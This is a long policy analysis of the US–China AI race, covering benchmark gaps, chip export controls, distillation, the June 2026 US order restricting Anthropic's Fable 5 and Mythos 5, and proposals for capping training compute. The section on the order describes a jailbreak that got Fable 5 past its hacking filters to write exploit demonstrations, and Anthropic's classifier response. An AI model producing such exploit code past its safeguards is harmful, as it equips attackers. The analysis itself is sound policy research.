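In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, published the most favourable comparison for China. It found that top Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind US models on benchmark scores, down from about 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The latest figure compares DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, with Anthropic's best score of 83.4. A gap in test scores doesn't show how many months behind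 the Chinese models are, and scores bunch together on tests that strong models mostly pass, as V4 Pro's mathematics results show. The gap has narrowed on LiveBench, but that is weak evidence that China has almost caught up in general.

Most of the evidence suggests that the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind in 2026. The gap is no wider than it was from 2023 to 2025, and may be slightly narrower.

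### Prediction and measurement

80,000 Hours, a non-profit concerned about AI risk, says in *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) that the United States has about 16 times China's compute. It says this gap alone should put China about 13 months behind, but that the measured lag is about six and a half months.

80,000 Hours attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. It cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap and has the same effect as having four times as many chips. The two figures are consistent, because cutting a 16-fold deficit to fourfold halves its logarithm and so halves the delay.

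The 16-fold ratio is more doubtful. It resembles a count of who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American cloud companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, about 14 times the Chinese companies' share. But that count leaves out the chips that Chinese firms smuggle and rent. With those included, ChinaTalk's total gives China 14 per cent of the world's compute, against roughly 72 per cent in the United States. The formula converts that fivefold deficit into about 7 months, without any help from distillation. The two sets of percentages come from different sources and don't match exactly, but switching from one to the other changes the prediction by 5 months, nearly as much as distillation is supposed to explain.

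Individual models fit the formula less well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 11 times as much compute as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which implies a delay of nearly 11 months. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 with a slightly lower score, so the true delay was around 7 months. xAI used about 86 times as much compute for Grok 4 as Moonshot did for K2.5, which implies a delay of some 20 months, yet K2.5 came out within seven months of Grok 4 and scored slightly higher. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but the formula is still clearly better at describing whole industries than at ranking single models, because a single model's score also depends on how good its developers' choices were.

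Separate evidence suggests that distillation helps. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, says Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. A person familiar with Z.ai told Reuters that its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was late partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design.

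The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor hacking results. A model trained on another model's answers could well be weak wherever that model refuses to answer. But GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this pattern. Anthropic also accuses GLM-5.2's developer of distillation, yet in CAISI's tests the model was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

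The controls caused only part of the total lag. If free access to chips would have roughly doubled China's compute, as the licence applications suggest, the formula gives a delay of about three months, or about six if it would have quadrupled it. Beijing caused some of that delay itself by holding up H200 imports. The rest of the lag would exist without any restrictions, because American companies have more money and started ahead.

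The same calculation implies that without smuggled and rented chips, China would have had about half as much compute as it did, and its models would have been roughly another three months behind. Both figures are rough, but a delay of several years would require a far larger shortage than the controls have produced.

### Experiments, customers and revenue

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls have more effect on a whole AI industry than on any single training run. A developer short of chips can still devote most of them to one important model, but it then has fewer left for everything else.

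Much of the compute in an AI project goes to research. Before the final training run, a developer tests designs and data on smaller models, and afterwards it refines the result. Cunningham estimates that the final run may take a fifth or less of a project's compute. DeepSeek's claim in early 2025 to have trained a leading model for about $6 million misled people who took it as the cost of developing one, because the sum covered the final run and left out the earlier experiments.

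Less compute also means fewer attempts at a new model. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. According to The Business Times, a person with knowledge of the company said Moonshot expects the time between releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, because chips available in China could not replace it. The formula gives a six-month delay for a developer that loses about three-quarters of its compute, which is a plausible loss for a company that prefers to rent abroad. However, the source is anonymous, and Moonshot is already looking for compute in Europe.

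Serving customers is the other large use of chips. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones. Cunningham finds this ratio reasonable for running models and estimates how many tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) these chips could process. They could handle 11 to 17 trillion a day if they mostly ran V4 Flash, the smaller version of V4, or 3 to 5 trillion if they ran only V4 Pro. DeepSeek's paying customers seem to need between 3 and 10 trillion a day.

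DeepSeek could therefore meet its current demand on these chips with its smaller model, V4 Flash, but perhaps not with its best one. V4 Flash already handles about 70 per cent of the traffic from AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips, so its total capacity is larger than this.

Epoch AI estimates that six leading Chinese firms together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, but the chip shortage is only one reason for the gap. The Business Times describes a brutal price war in a market with more than 1,100 language models, and DeepSeek and Tencent offer their chatbots for free. Chinese firms also charge low prices abroad. AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 at Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus and $1.19 at DeepSeek's price for V4 Pro. A company turning customers away for lack of chips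 would normally charge more than that. The revenue gap is therefore poor evidence of how much damage the controls did.

### How scarcity changed the research

Chinese developers have put a great deal of work into models that need less compute. The main technique is the sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of itself for each token. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says its LongCat 2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, but uses about 48 billion of them at a time. A common approximation for the compute needed to train a model is:

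operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training on the 35 trillion tokens that Meituan reports would take about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. A model that used all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token would need 33 times as many. Kimi K3 also uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, 104 billion out of 2.8 trillion.

A chip shortage gives developers a stronger reason to build sparse models, and to accept the engineering difficulty of spreading them over many machines, but it did not create the approach. Google researchers published very large sparse language models in 2021, before the present controls, and companies with plenty of chips also like to save money.

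Low-precision training has a similar history. DeepSeek trains its models with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit ones and less work to process. This seems unlikely to have been an adaptation to Chinese hardware, because Huawei's Ascend 910C does not directly support the 8-bit format DeepSeek uses, although the newer 950 series does.

The evidence that scarcity shaped the designs is clearer for memory. Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800 and called this its main bottleneck. It divided the training work among the chips in six ways and created a method for spreading one large block of the model across them. Inc. Russia (2026) reports DeepSeek's claim that V4.1 Flash needs a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as its predecessor to keep track of a conversation. HBM is the part China finds hardest to make, although it is expensive everywhere.

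Developers have also adapted their models to Chinese chips. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* describes V4 as the first leading Chinese model designed from the outset to run on domestic hardware, with engineers from DeepSeek and Huawei working together before its release. Eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on the first day. In September 2026 DeepSeek announced that it would work with Huawei on programming tools for Ascend chips, and it released some of the software publicly. DeepSeek probably would not have done this if it could have relied on a steady supply from Nvidia. But Beijing was also pressing firms to use domestic chips, so American policy is only partly responsible.

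The link between scarce compute and open release is weaker. Publishing a model lets other people run it on hardware they own or rent, which helps a developer with too few chips to serve users worldwide. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented Nvidia H200s and B200s. But Alibaba faces the same shortage and offers some of its best models, including Qwen3-Max, only through its own service. Open release looks more like a commercial choice that scarcity makes somewhat more attractive.

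### Which chips trained the recent models

Claims that Chinese firms now train leading models on Chinese chips would considerably weaken the case for the controls if true. These claims are often vague, because "training" covers several stages. The first and most demanding is pre-training, in which the model learns from trillions of tokens. In the later stages, developers mostly have the model generate answers and reward the good ones. This is closer to ordinary use and suits Huawei's chips better.

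DeepSeek said it had optimised V4 for Huawei's platform, and Reuters reported that Ascend chips did some of the training. Eye on China cites several sources who suggest a mix of Nvidia H800s and Huawei 910Cs. Cunningham concludes that DeepSeek's Huawei fleet could plausibly do much of the later training, but that nothing published shows it did the pre-training. Blablová and Rahman found in 2025 that DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu still relied mainly on Nvidia.

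Meituan's claim that it trained LongCat entirely on more than 50,000 domestic chips is stronger, because the details it gives are consistent with one another. The memory limit it describes suggests chips like Huawei's older 910B, and at a realistic efficiency 50,000 of those could have finished the final run in about 33 days. No outsider has verified the account. If it is accurate, China can carry out a large training run on its own chips. But LongCat performs at about the level of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, so it doesn't show that China can produce a leading model that way.

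Kimi K3 would be a harder test of Chinese chips. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs could complete a pre-training run of K3's size in about 49 days, or 33 to 146 depending on how well the cluster worked, while the same number of Nvidia GB300s would take about five. A determined developer could wait seven weeks, but would find it harder to keep that many chips free for most of a year, since the experiments and later training would take several times as much compute as the run itself. Reuters' sources say that Moonshot now plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months as the restrictions on chips and distillation tighten together. If Moonshot has to train K4 on Chinese chips, the model's release date and scores will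 be better evidence of what Chinese hardware can do than any claims made so far.

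## Restrictions on AI models and limits on training compute

Chip controls make it harder for a foreign developer to build a good model, but a government can also regulate developers directly. It can require a licence before foreigners use a finished model, as the United States did for 18 days in June 2026. It could also cap the compute that anyone may use to train a model, though no government has yet tried this.

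### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong filters against hacking requests. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer filters, only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

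On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. This covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick gave no details of the danger. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

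Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a second letter, dated 26 June, in which Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5 but kept it for Fable 5. The partners who regained access were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

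### How dangerous was the flaw?

Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a company both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An official cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also said that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

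Anthropic says the technique mostly consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

These are a company's tests of its own product, but they have some outside support. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who read the findings and thought Amazon's team had asked only what "normal defenders would ask AI". Officials could still reasonably have worried that a narrow bypass would lead to a general one, since Fable's filters blocked access to Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic says nobody had found a general bypass by 30 June, and S&P Global's account of the July hearing contains no evidence from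 Kessler that anyone had.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets BIS require a licence where an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. He applied these powers to every foreigner in the world, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has normally used such letters to restrict dealings with specific counterparties.

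A more basic objection is that Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. Under the export regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users send prompts and receive answers without seeing the model's code or its weights (the numbers set during training). BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export.

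The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which uses the model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the country does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation is a similar kind of reconstruction.

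Rozenshtein offers a narrower argument for the government, that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item, such as a hacking tool. That might justify blocking dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

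The critics have the better argument on ordinary use of the models, but the government's argument is much stronger on the weights. The order's legal weakness made little difference in June because Anthropic complied at once. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down (The Next Web (2026)), and Lutnick withdrew it a week later.

### What the 18 days achieved

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests, and Anthropic says that model could find the same flaws, so the change seems to have added little security against this technique. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, by a former head of US export controls, warns that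 no technical fix of this kind is permanent, and Anthropic thinks perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

The government gained more in access and information. In a letter cited by the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick said he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks. Anthropic has promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing.

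Some of this would probably have happened anyway. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and a 2 June executive order had already called for a voluntary scheme in which developers show officials new models up to 30 days before release. The June letter added a threat to that scheme. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that developers who stay out now know BIS can restrict the spread of their models. Another American developer limited its new models to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request.

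The order formally denied technology to foreigners, but in practice it coerced an American company. It didn't restrict training, so it can hardly have slowed AI development beyond the time that some of Anthropic's foreign researchers lost.

The order also harmed allies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models stunted their cyber capabilities. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) adds that companies that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, usually with no contractual remedy. When Lutnick withdrew the order, Anthropic's foreign Mythos partners were still waiting for access. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis) argues that Europeans should not see the order as a deliberate move against them. This is probably right about the motive, because American customers lost the models too,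 but Lutnick made no exception for allies.

### Why models are harder to control than chips

A model that runs only on its developer's servers is easy to withdraw. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in an evening, while a chip smuggled to Shanghai will work for years. Withholding such a model from only some people is much harder, because the developer sees a user's account and text but not their nationality. Even a strict check would miss a foreign user who borrowed an American's account.

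Model weights are a clearer target for export controls, but they are easy to copy. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. The engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 4.8 petabytes of training data could have fitted about 1,700 copies on their drives. Someone who steals a set of weights can copy it at almost no cost, whereas chip smugglers have to buy and move every chip.

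The Biden administration tried to control model weights in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, exporters would have needed a licence to send the weights of closed models abroad if the models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, although BIS believed no model had yet reached that level. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers trained on chips subject to US controls.

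BIS exempted published weights, since anyone could already download them. It also exempted closed models trained with less compute than the largest published one. A bigger open model from any country would therefore have raised the threshold for the controls. The control had little chance to work because the Trump administration soon abandoned the whole rule. BIS formally removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

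Open-weight models limit what licensing closed models can achieve, much as freely available code undermined earlier American controls on encryption. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July 2026, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests. The best closed American models were still far more reliable, completing the simulated network attack six or seven times in ten, compared with one in ten for K3. Licensing can restrict access to that extra ability only until an open model matches it, which at recent rates takes roughly four to eight months.

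### Proposals for a cap on training

A cap on training compute would apply before a model exists to copy or steal. Most supporters of a cap want to slow AI development in every country, including their own, because they fear that people will lose control of advanced AI. This differs from the aim of the chip controls.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) set out one such plan, a "Compute Pause Button". One of them works with PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Their example thresholds are 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster of chips.

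These thresholds are far apart in practice. The time a training run takes is:

days = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 86,400)

A cluster of roughly 10,000 H100s has a peak speed of 10¹⁹ operations per second, a tenth of the example limit on cluster size. At 40 per cent of that speed, it would finish a 10²⁵-operation training run in about 29 days. A limit on cluster size would therefore not be enough to enforce the limit on training runs, and inspectors would also need to know what the chips had been used for.

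A ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would also be strict, because GPT-4, a model from 2023, took about twice as much compute to train. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest the figure as a possible starting threshold for closer scrutiny and want an expert panel to revise it.

Enforcing a cap would take several kinds of control:

- **A chip register** would record who owns each AI chip and where it is, with documents following it through every sale.
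- **Production controls** would track the key materials and machines, and could limit how many chips factories make.
- **Cloud reporting** would require data centres to identify customers who rent large amounts of compute.
- **Hardware limits** would make chips stop after a set number of operations, or stop them from joining large clusters.
- **Inspections** would check the records against the chips themselves.

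Some of the oversight a global cap would need already exists for other purposes. The customer checks in the November 2026 rule, for example, cover whether a customer is training a model on behalf of a Chinese company. Factories also need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless BIS recognises the designer, which gives officials some view of production. But these rules mainly target China and a few other countries, while a global cap would also require similar information about American developers.

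### How much a cap would slow progress

The effect can be estimated with the same reasoning as for a chip shortage. Suppose developers' training compute grows p-fold a year and their algorithms become a times as efficient. Without a cap, effective compute grows by p × a each year. Once a fixed cap starts to bind, only the algorithms improve, and progress continues at this share of its former rate:

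ln a ÷ ln (p × a)

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, progress under the cap would continue at about 41 per cent of its usual rate (ln 3 ÷ ln 15, or 1.10 ÷ 2.71). After three years, the best models would be about 21 months behind where they would otherwise have been. If efficiency grows sixfold instead, the delay would be about 17 months. A cap set at ten times the size of today's largest run would have no effect until developers reached it, after about 17 months.

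This argument rests on assumed growth rates rather than evidence from an actual cap. The closest real case is China's chip shortage, which seems to have delayed Chinese developers by a few months. However, they could learn from American models whose developers faced no such limit. Under a worldwide cap, nobody would be ahead to copy from, so the delay could be longer than China's experience suggests. It would also be longer if finding better algorithms requires large experiments that the cap prevents.

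### What would weaken it

A fixed cap would steadily weaken as algorithms improved. DeepSeek's V3.2, which easily outscores GPT-4, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, well below the example limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the cap whenever a developer reached a known level of performance with less compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a 10²⁵ limit would have to fall to about 10²⁴ after two years to keep permitted models from becoming more capable. Around 1,100 H100s could then reach the lower limit in a month, so inspectors would have to monitor many more data centres.

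Developers could also use more compute after training. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best one, and a cap on training compute would not count any of this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) accepts that an agreement may eventually have to cover running models too. Limiting chip production would restrict both training and use, but it would also make ordinary AI services scarcer.

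Developers could also get around a cap by splitting a training run between sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips could work together on a large run. One possible answer is to let groups of perhaps 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. During training, separate groups must share corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of corrections at 16 bits each is 200 gigabytes, while a text answer is usually a few kilobytes. A slow connection would therefore let the chips serve customers but make joint training very inefficient. This limit too would weaken if developers learned to train with much less communication.

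Countries outside the agreement are a further problem. Woodward and Rogoyski put the American and Chinese share of frontier computing power at about 90 per cent, so a deal between the two would cover most of it. But the remaining tenth of the world's roughly 20 million H100 equivalents is still 2 million, enough for about 200 simultaneous month-long training runs of 10²⁵ operations each. The United States and China would have to bring in other countries or keep controlling the chips that reach them.

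### Which checks are ready

Inspectors could start counting chips now if governments gave them access. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the technical tools for making inspections less intrusive still needed years of research.

| Method | What it would show | Readiness in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Usable at once, with access |
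| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects or false records | Strong precedents |
| Location checks built into chips | Roughly where each chip is | Needed better protection against tampering |
| Limits on data links | Chips cannot easily join a large run | Probably needed only minor changes to existing equipment |
| Re-running part of a declared job | The records are true | Needed a data centre that both sides trust |
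| Secure processor attached to each chip | What the chip is computing | One version possible in under two years |

Location checks depend on a secret key in each chip. A government that extracted the key could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This threat is more serious under a treaty than in ordinary smuggling, because the cheat may be a state with excellent engineers. A register would also have to account for chips that have already gone missing, including the several hundred thousand H100 equivalents that smugglers have probably taken to China.

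Scher and Thiergart are fairly hopeful, because they think physical access can often make up for missing technology. Their view assumes governments want an agreement badly enough to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most sensitive buildings. Inspectors would also face a large accounting problem, because to rule out a secret training run they must show that the chip time they cannot explain is too little to complete one.

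The United States has computing capacity equivalent to roughly 14 million H100 chips. A month-long training run of 10²⁵ operations would use about 0.07 per cent of that capacity, so inspectors enforcing a cap at that level would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent of it. With a cap of 10²⁷, a hidden month-long run would use about 7 per cent and would be much easier to notice. But that cap would also permit runs nearly 50 times the size of GPT-4's.

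## Side effects on trade, allies and cooperation

Export controls have caused American suppliers to lose some customers, and China has responded by withholding minerals that American manufacturers need. Allied countries have also had to give up sales. Critics think the controls make an agreement on AI safety less likely, while some defenders expect them to provide leverage to negotiate one.

### Lost sales

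When BIS began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion, and it later booked about $4.5 billion. The charge covered stock it could not easily sell outside China and further parts it had already committed to buying.

Nvidia's revenue growth soon far exceeded this loss. NVIDIA (2025) reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter to October 2025. A year later quarterly revenue had reached $115.8 billion, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), or about $5.5 billion every four days. The company forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, which includes no sales of data-centre processors to China.

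The charge leaves out the sales Nvidia never made. In 2023 China and other restricted destinations accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If China alone had kept that share, Nvidia would have sold about $24 billion to $33 billion more in the quarter to October 2026. The true loss is probably far smaller, because this calculation assumes that Chinese firms would have raised their spending as fast as American ones, and that Nvidia could have made the extra chips. Huang said in November 2025 that Nvidia's cloud processors were sold out. When demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell chips to other customers if it is barred from selling them in China.

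Most suppliers have fared worse than Nvidia. In *Securing Technological Leadership*, a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) examined American firms whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or two related lists. They matched the listings to a database of suppliers and customers, then measured how far the suppliers' share prices departed from the predictions of a standard model between 10 days before each announcement and 20 days after it. The sample covers 250 events and 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022.

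The average supplier's shares fell by 2.5 per cent, or $857 million. Multiplying by the number of suppliers gives the study's headline loss:

$857 million × 156 ≈ $130 billion

Crosignani and colleagues compared sales and jobs at affected suppliers with those at other American exporters to China in the same industry and size group, from three years before a listing to three years after.

| Outcome for affected suppliers | Change after the listing |
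|---|---|
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by 25% of its average |
| Cash flow | Down by 20% of its average |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

Banks also cut their term lending to these firms, charged higher interest margins and shortened the loans, though they left credit lines alone.

Much of the damage came from suppliers' caution. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones. A supplier can be liable if an unlisted customer passes its goods to a listed one, and some firms may have expected further listings. Over three years, the suppliers found no significant number of replacement customers in the United States or allied countries.

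The $130 billion is the sum of falls in share value over 12 years, not an annual loss of sales. It also seems to apply the average percentage fall to the average company's value, which would overstate the total if the largest companies' shares fell by a smaller percentage. For the sales and jobs results, Crosignani and colleagues left out 17 suppliers whose sharpest share-price fall did not come from the first listing. Including them gave similar but noisier results. More importantly, the share-price events end in 2022, so the study measures the cost of blacklisting customers and provides little evidence on the AI chip rules that followed.

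CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes a worse possibility, a "death spiral" in which lower revenue leads to less research, then weaker products, then still lower revenue. In 2022 China bought 31.4 per cent of the world's chips, and American firms supplied 53.4 per cent of that market, so a complete break with China would have put about 17 per cent of world chip sales at risk. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models such a break, but acknowledges that the actual controls are much more limited.

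CSIS cites steady capital spending as a sign that no spiral had begun. This is reassuring about investment in factories and equipment, but a chip designer like Nvidia invests mainly in research, which the study's main results don't cover.

### Retaliation through minerals

China's best means of retaliation is its hold on minerals used in electronics and weapons. It supplied 99 per cent of the world's gallium in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. It also mines 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets and refines 91 per cent, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Beijing has tightened its controls repeatedly since 2023, though not always because of chips. The table lists four of the main steps.

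| Start | Chinese measure | American action it followed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Chip controls | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | Wider controls on chip technology and equipment | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
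| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | Worldwide tariffs | Not part of the 2025 suspension |
| October 2025 | Broader rare-earth controls | Rule on subsidiaries of listed companies | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China's October 2025 controls on rare earths resembled America's foreign direct product rule. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) explains that they covered technology in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. He then met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, and both sides backed down.

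The United States delayed its Affiliates Rule in return for the suspension, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). The rule would have extended the Entity List's restrictions to subsidiaries half owned by listed companies, so that those companies could not avoid the restrictions by trading through them. BIS had also dropped its licence requirements for design software in July 2025, so Chinese pressure helped undo two recent American measures. It did not make Washington give up its chip thresholds or its controls on lithography and memory.

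China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the US Commerce Department announced the remote-access rule of November 2026, but the rule took effect on schedule. A week after its threat, the ministry extended the suspension of its mineral ban by two months, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that bringing back the rare-earth controls would wreck a truce Beijing had worked hard to get.

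The threat of retaliation may have more influence by deterring governments from issuing new rules. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* cites American media reports that Trump delayed tougher chip limits before he met Xi in Shenzhen that month. Trump himself said that he saw no sense in choosing to "insult China just before you get there". The delay only suggests that the threat deterred him, because he may have wanted a friendly summit more than he feared losing minerals.

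Suspending a ban has not restored normal trade either. Exporters still need Chinese licences, a requirement that can slow shipments without an announced ban, and Beijing still forbids sales to the American military. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged China to carry out its Busan commitments "fully and immediately", and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer named rare earths among those commitments.

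China's export controls on gallium also become less effective as other countries develop their own supply. Gallium prices jumped after the controls began in August 2023, and Western governments started funding their own refineries, much as American controls led Chinese chipmakers to buy from local toolmakers. But late in 2025 Tom's Hardware expected none of these projects to reach a large scale within a year.

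### Allies and countries that depend on them

A control on American firms alone gives foreign competitors a chance to take their sales. Crosignani and colleagues found that non-American suppliers of blacklisted Chinese companies earned more revenue after the listings, and that the effect was stronger for suppliers based in allied countries. They cite the example of ASML, which sold more machines to targeted Chinese firms for several years before the Dutch government restricted its exports too. American officials therefore have good reason to press allies for matching rules, which allied companies have good reason to resist.

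Japan followed the American controls in July 2023 by requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. South Korea was affected through its companies' factories in China. In August 2025 BIS withdrew the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American tools into those plants, and later replaced it with approvals they must renew each year. It treated TSMC's plant in Nanjing the same way. Existing production can continue, but one-year approvals make new investment risky because a chip plant takes years to pay for itself.

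The MATCH Act would put more pressure on allies, because it aims to stop their companies from servicing advanced Chinese plants even where their own governments allow it. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, told CNA that restrictions of this kind are probably "a pretty big red line for China". If he is right, allies could lose both Chinese customers and Chinese minerals because of a US law.

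Chatham House sees inconsistent US policy as a separate problem. Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan had to plan around the AI Diffusion Rule, then its withdrawal, then looser rules for the H200, while Congress tried to tighten controls again. Firms can adapt to strict or loose rules, but it is hard to plan a factory for a market that may close and reopen within a year.

Southeast Asian data-centre operators have a more direct complaint about the November 2026 rule, which may require them to get a licence to buy chips that a nearby American competitor can import under an exemption. The exemption helps BIS concentrate on riskier buyers, but it also favours American cloud companies.

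The June 2026 order to Anthropic showed countries that buy finished AI services how quickly they can lose access. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that dependence on a foreign model has become a security risk, because defenders of power grids and hospitals may need the best models to find flaws before attackers do. The usual answer is "sovereign AI", meaning models and data centres under a country's own control. Woodward and Rogoyski think governments can manage parts of this, such as running models on home soil and controlling the data, but that nearly all of them will fail to keep up in training the best models.

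The reason is the cost of a leading model, which Woodward and Rogoyski report grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. A government that could pay for one today would need 8 to 43 times as much money three years later.

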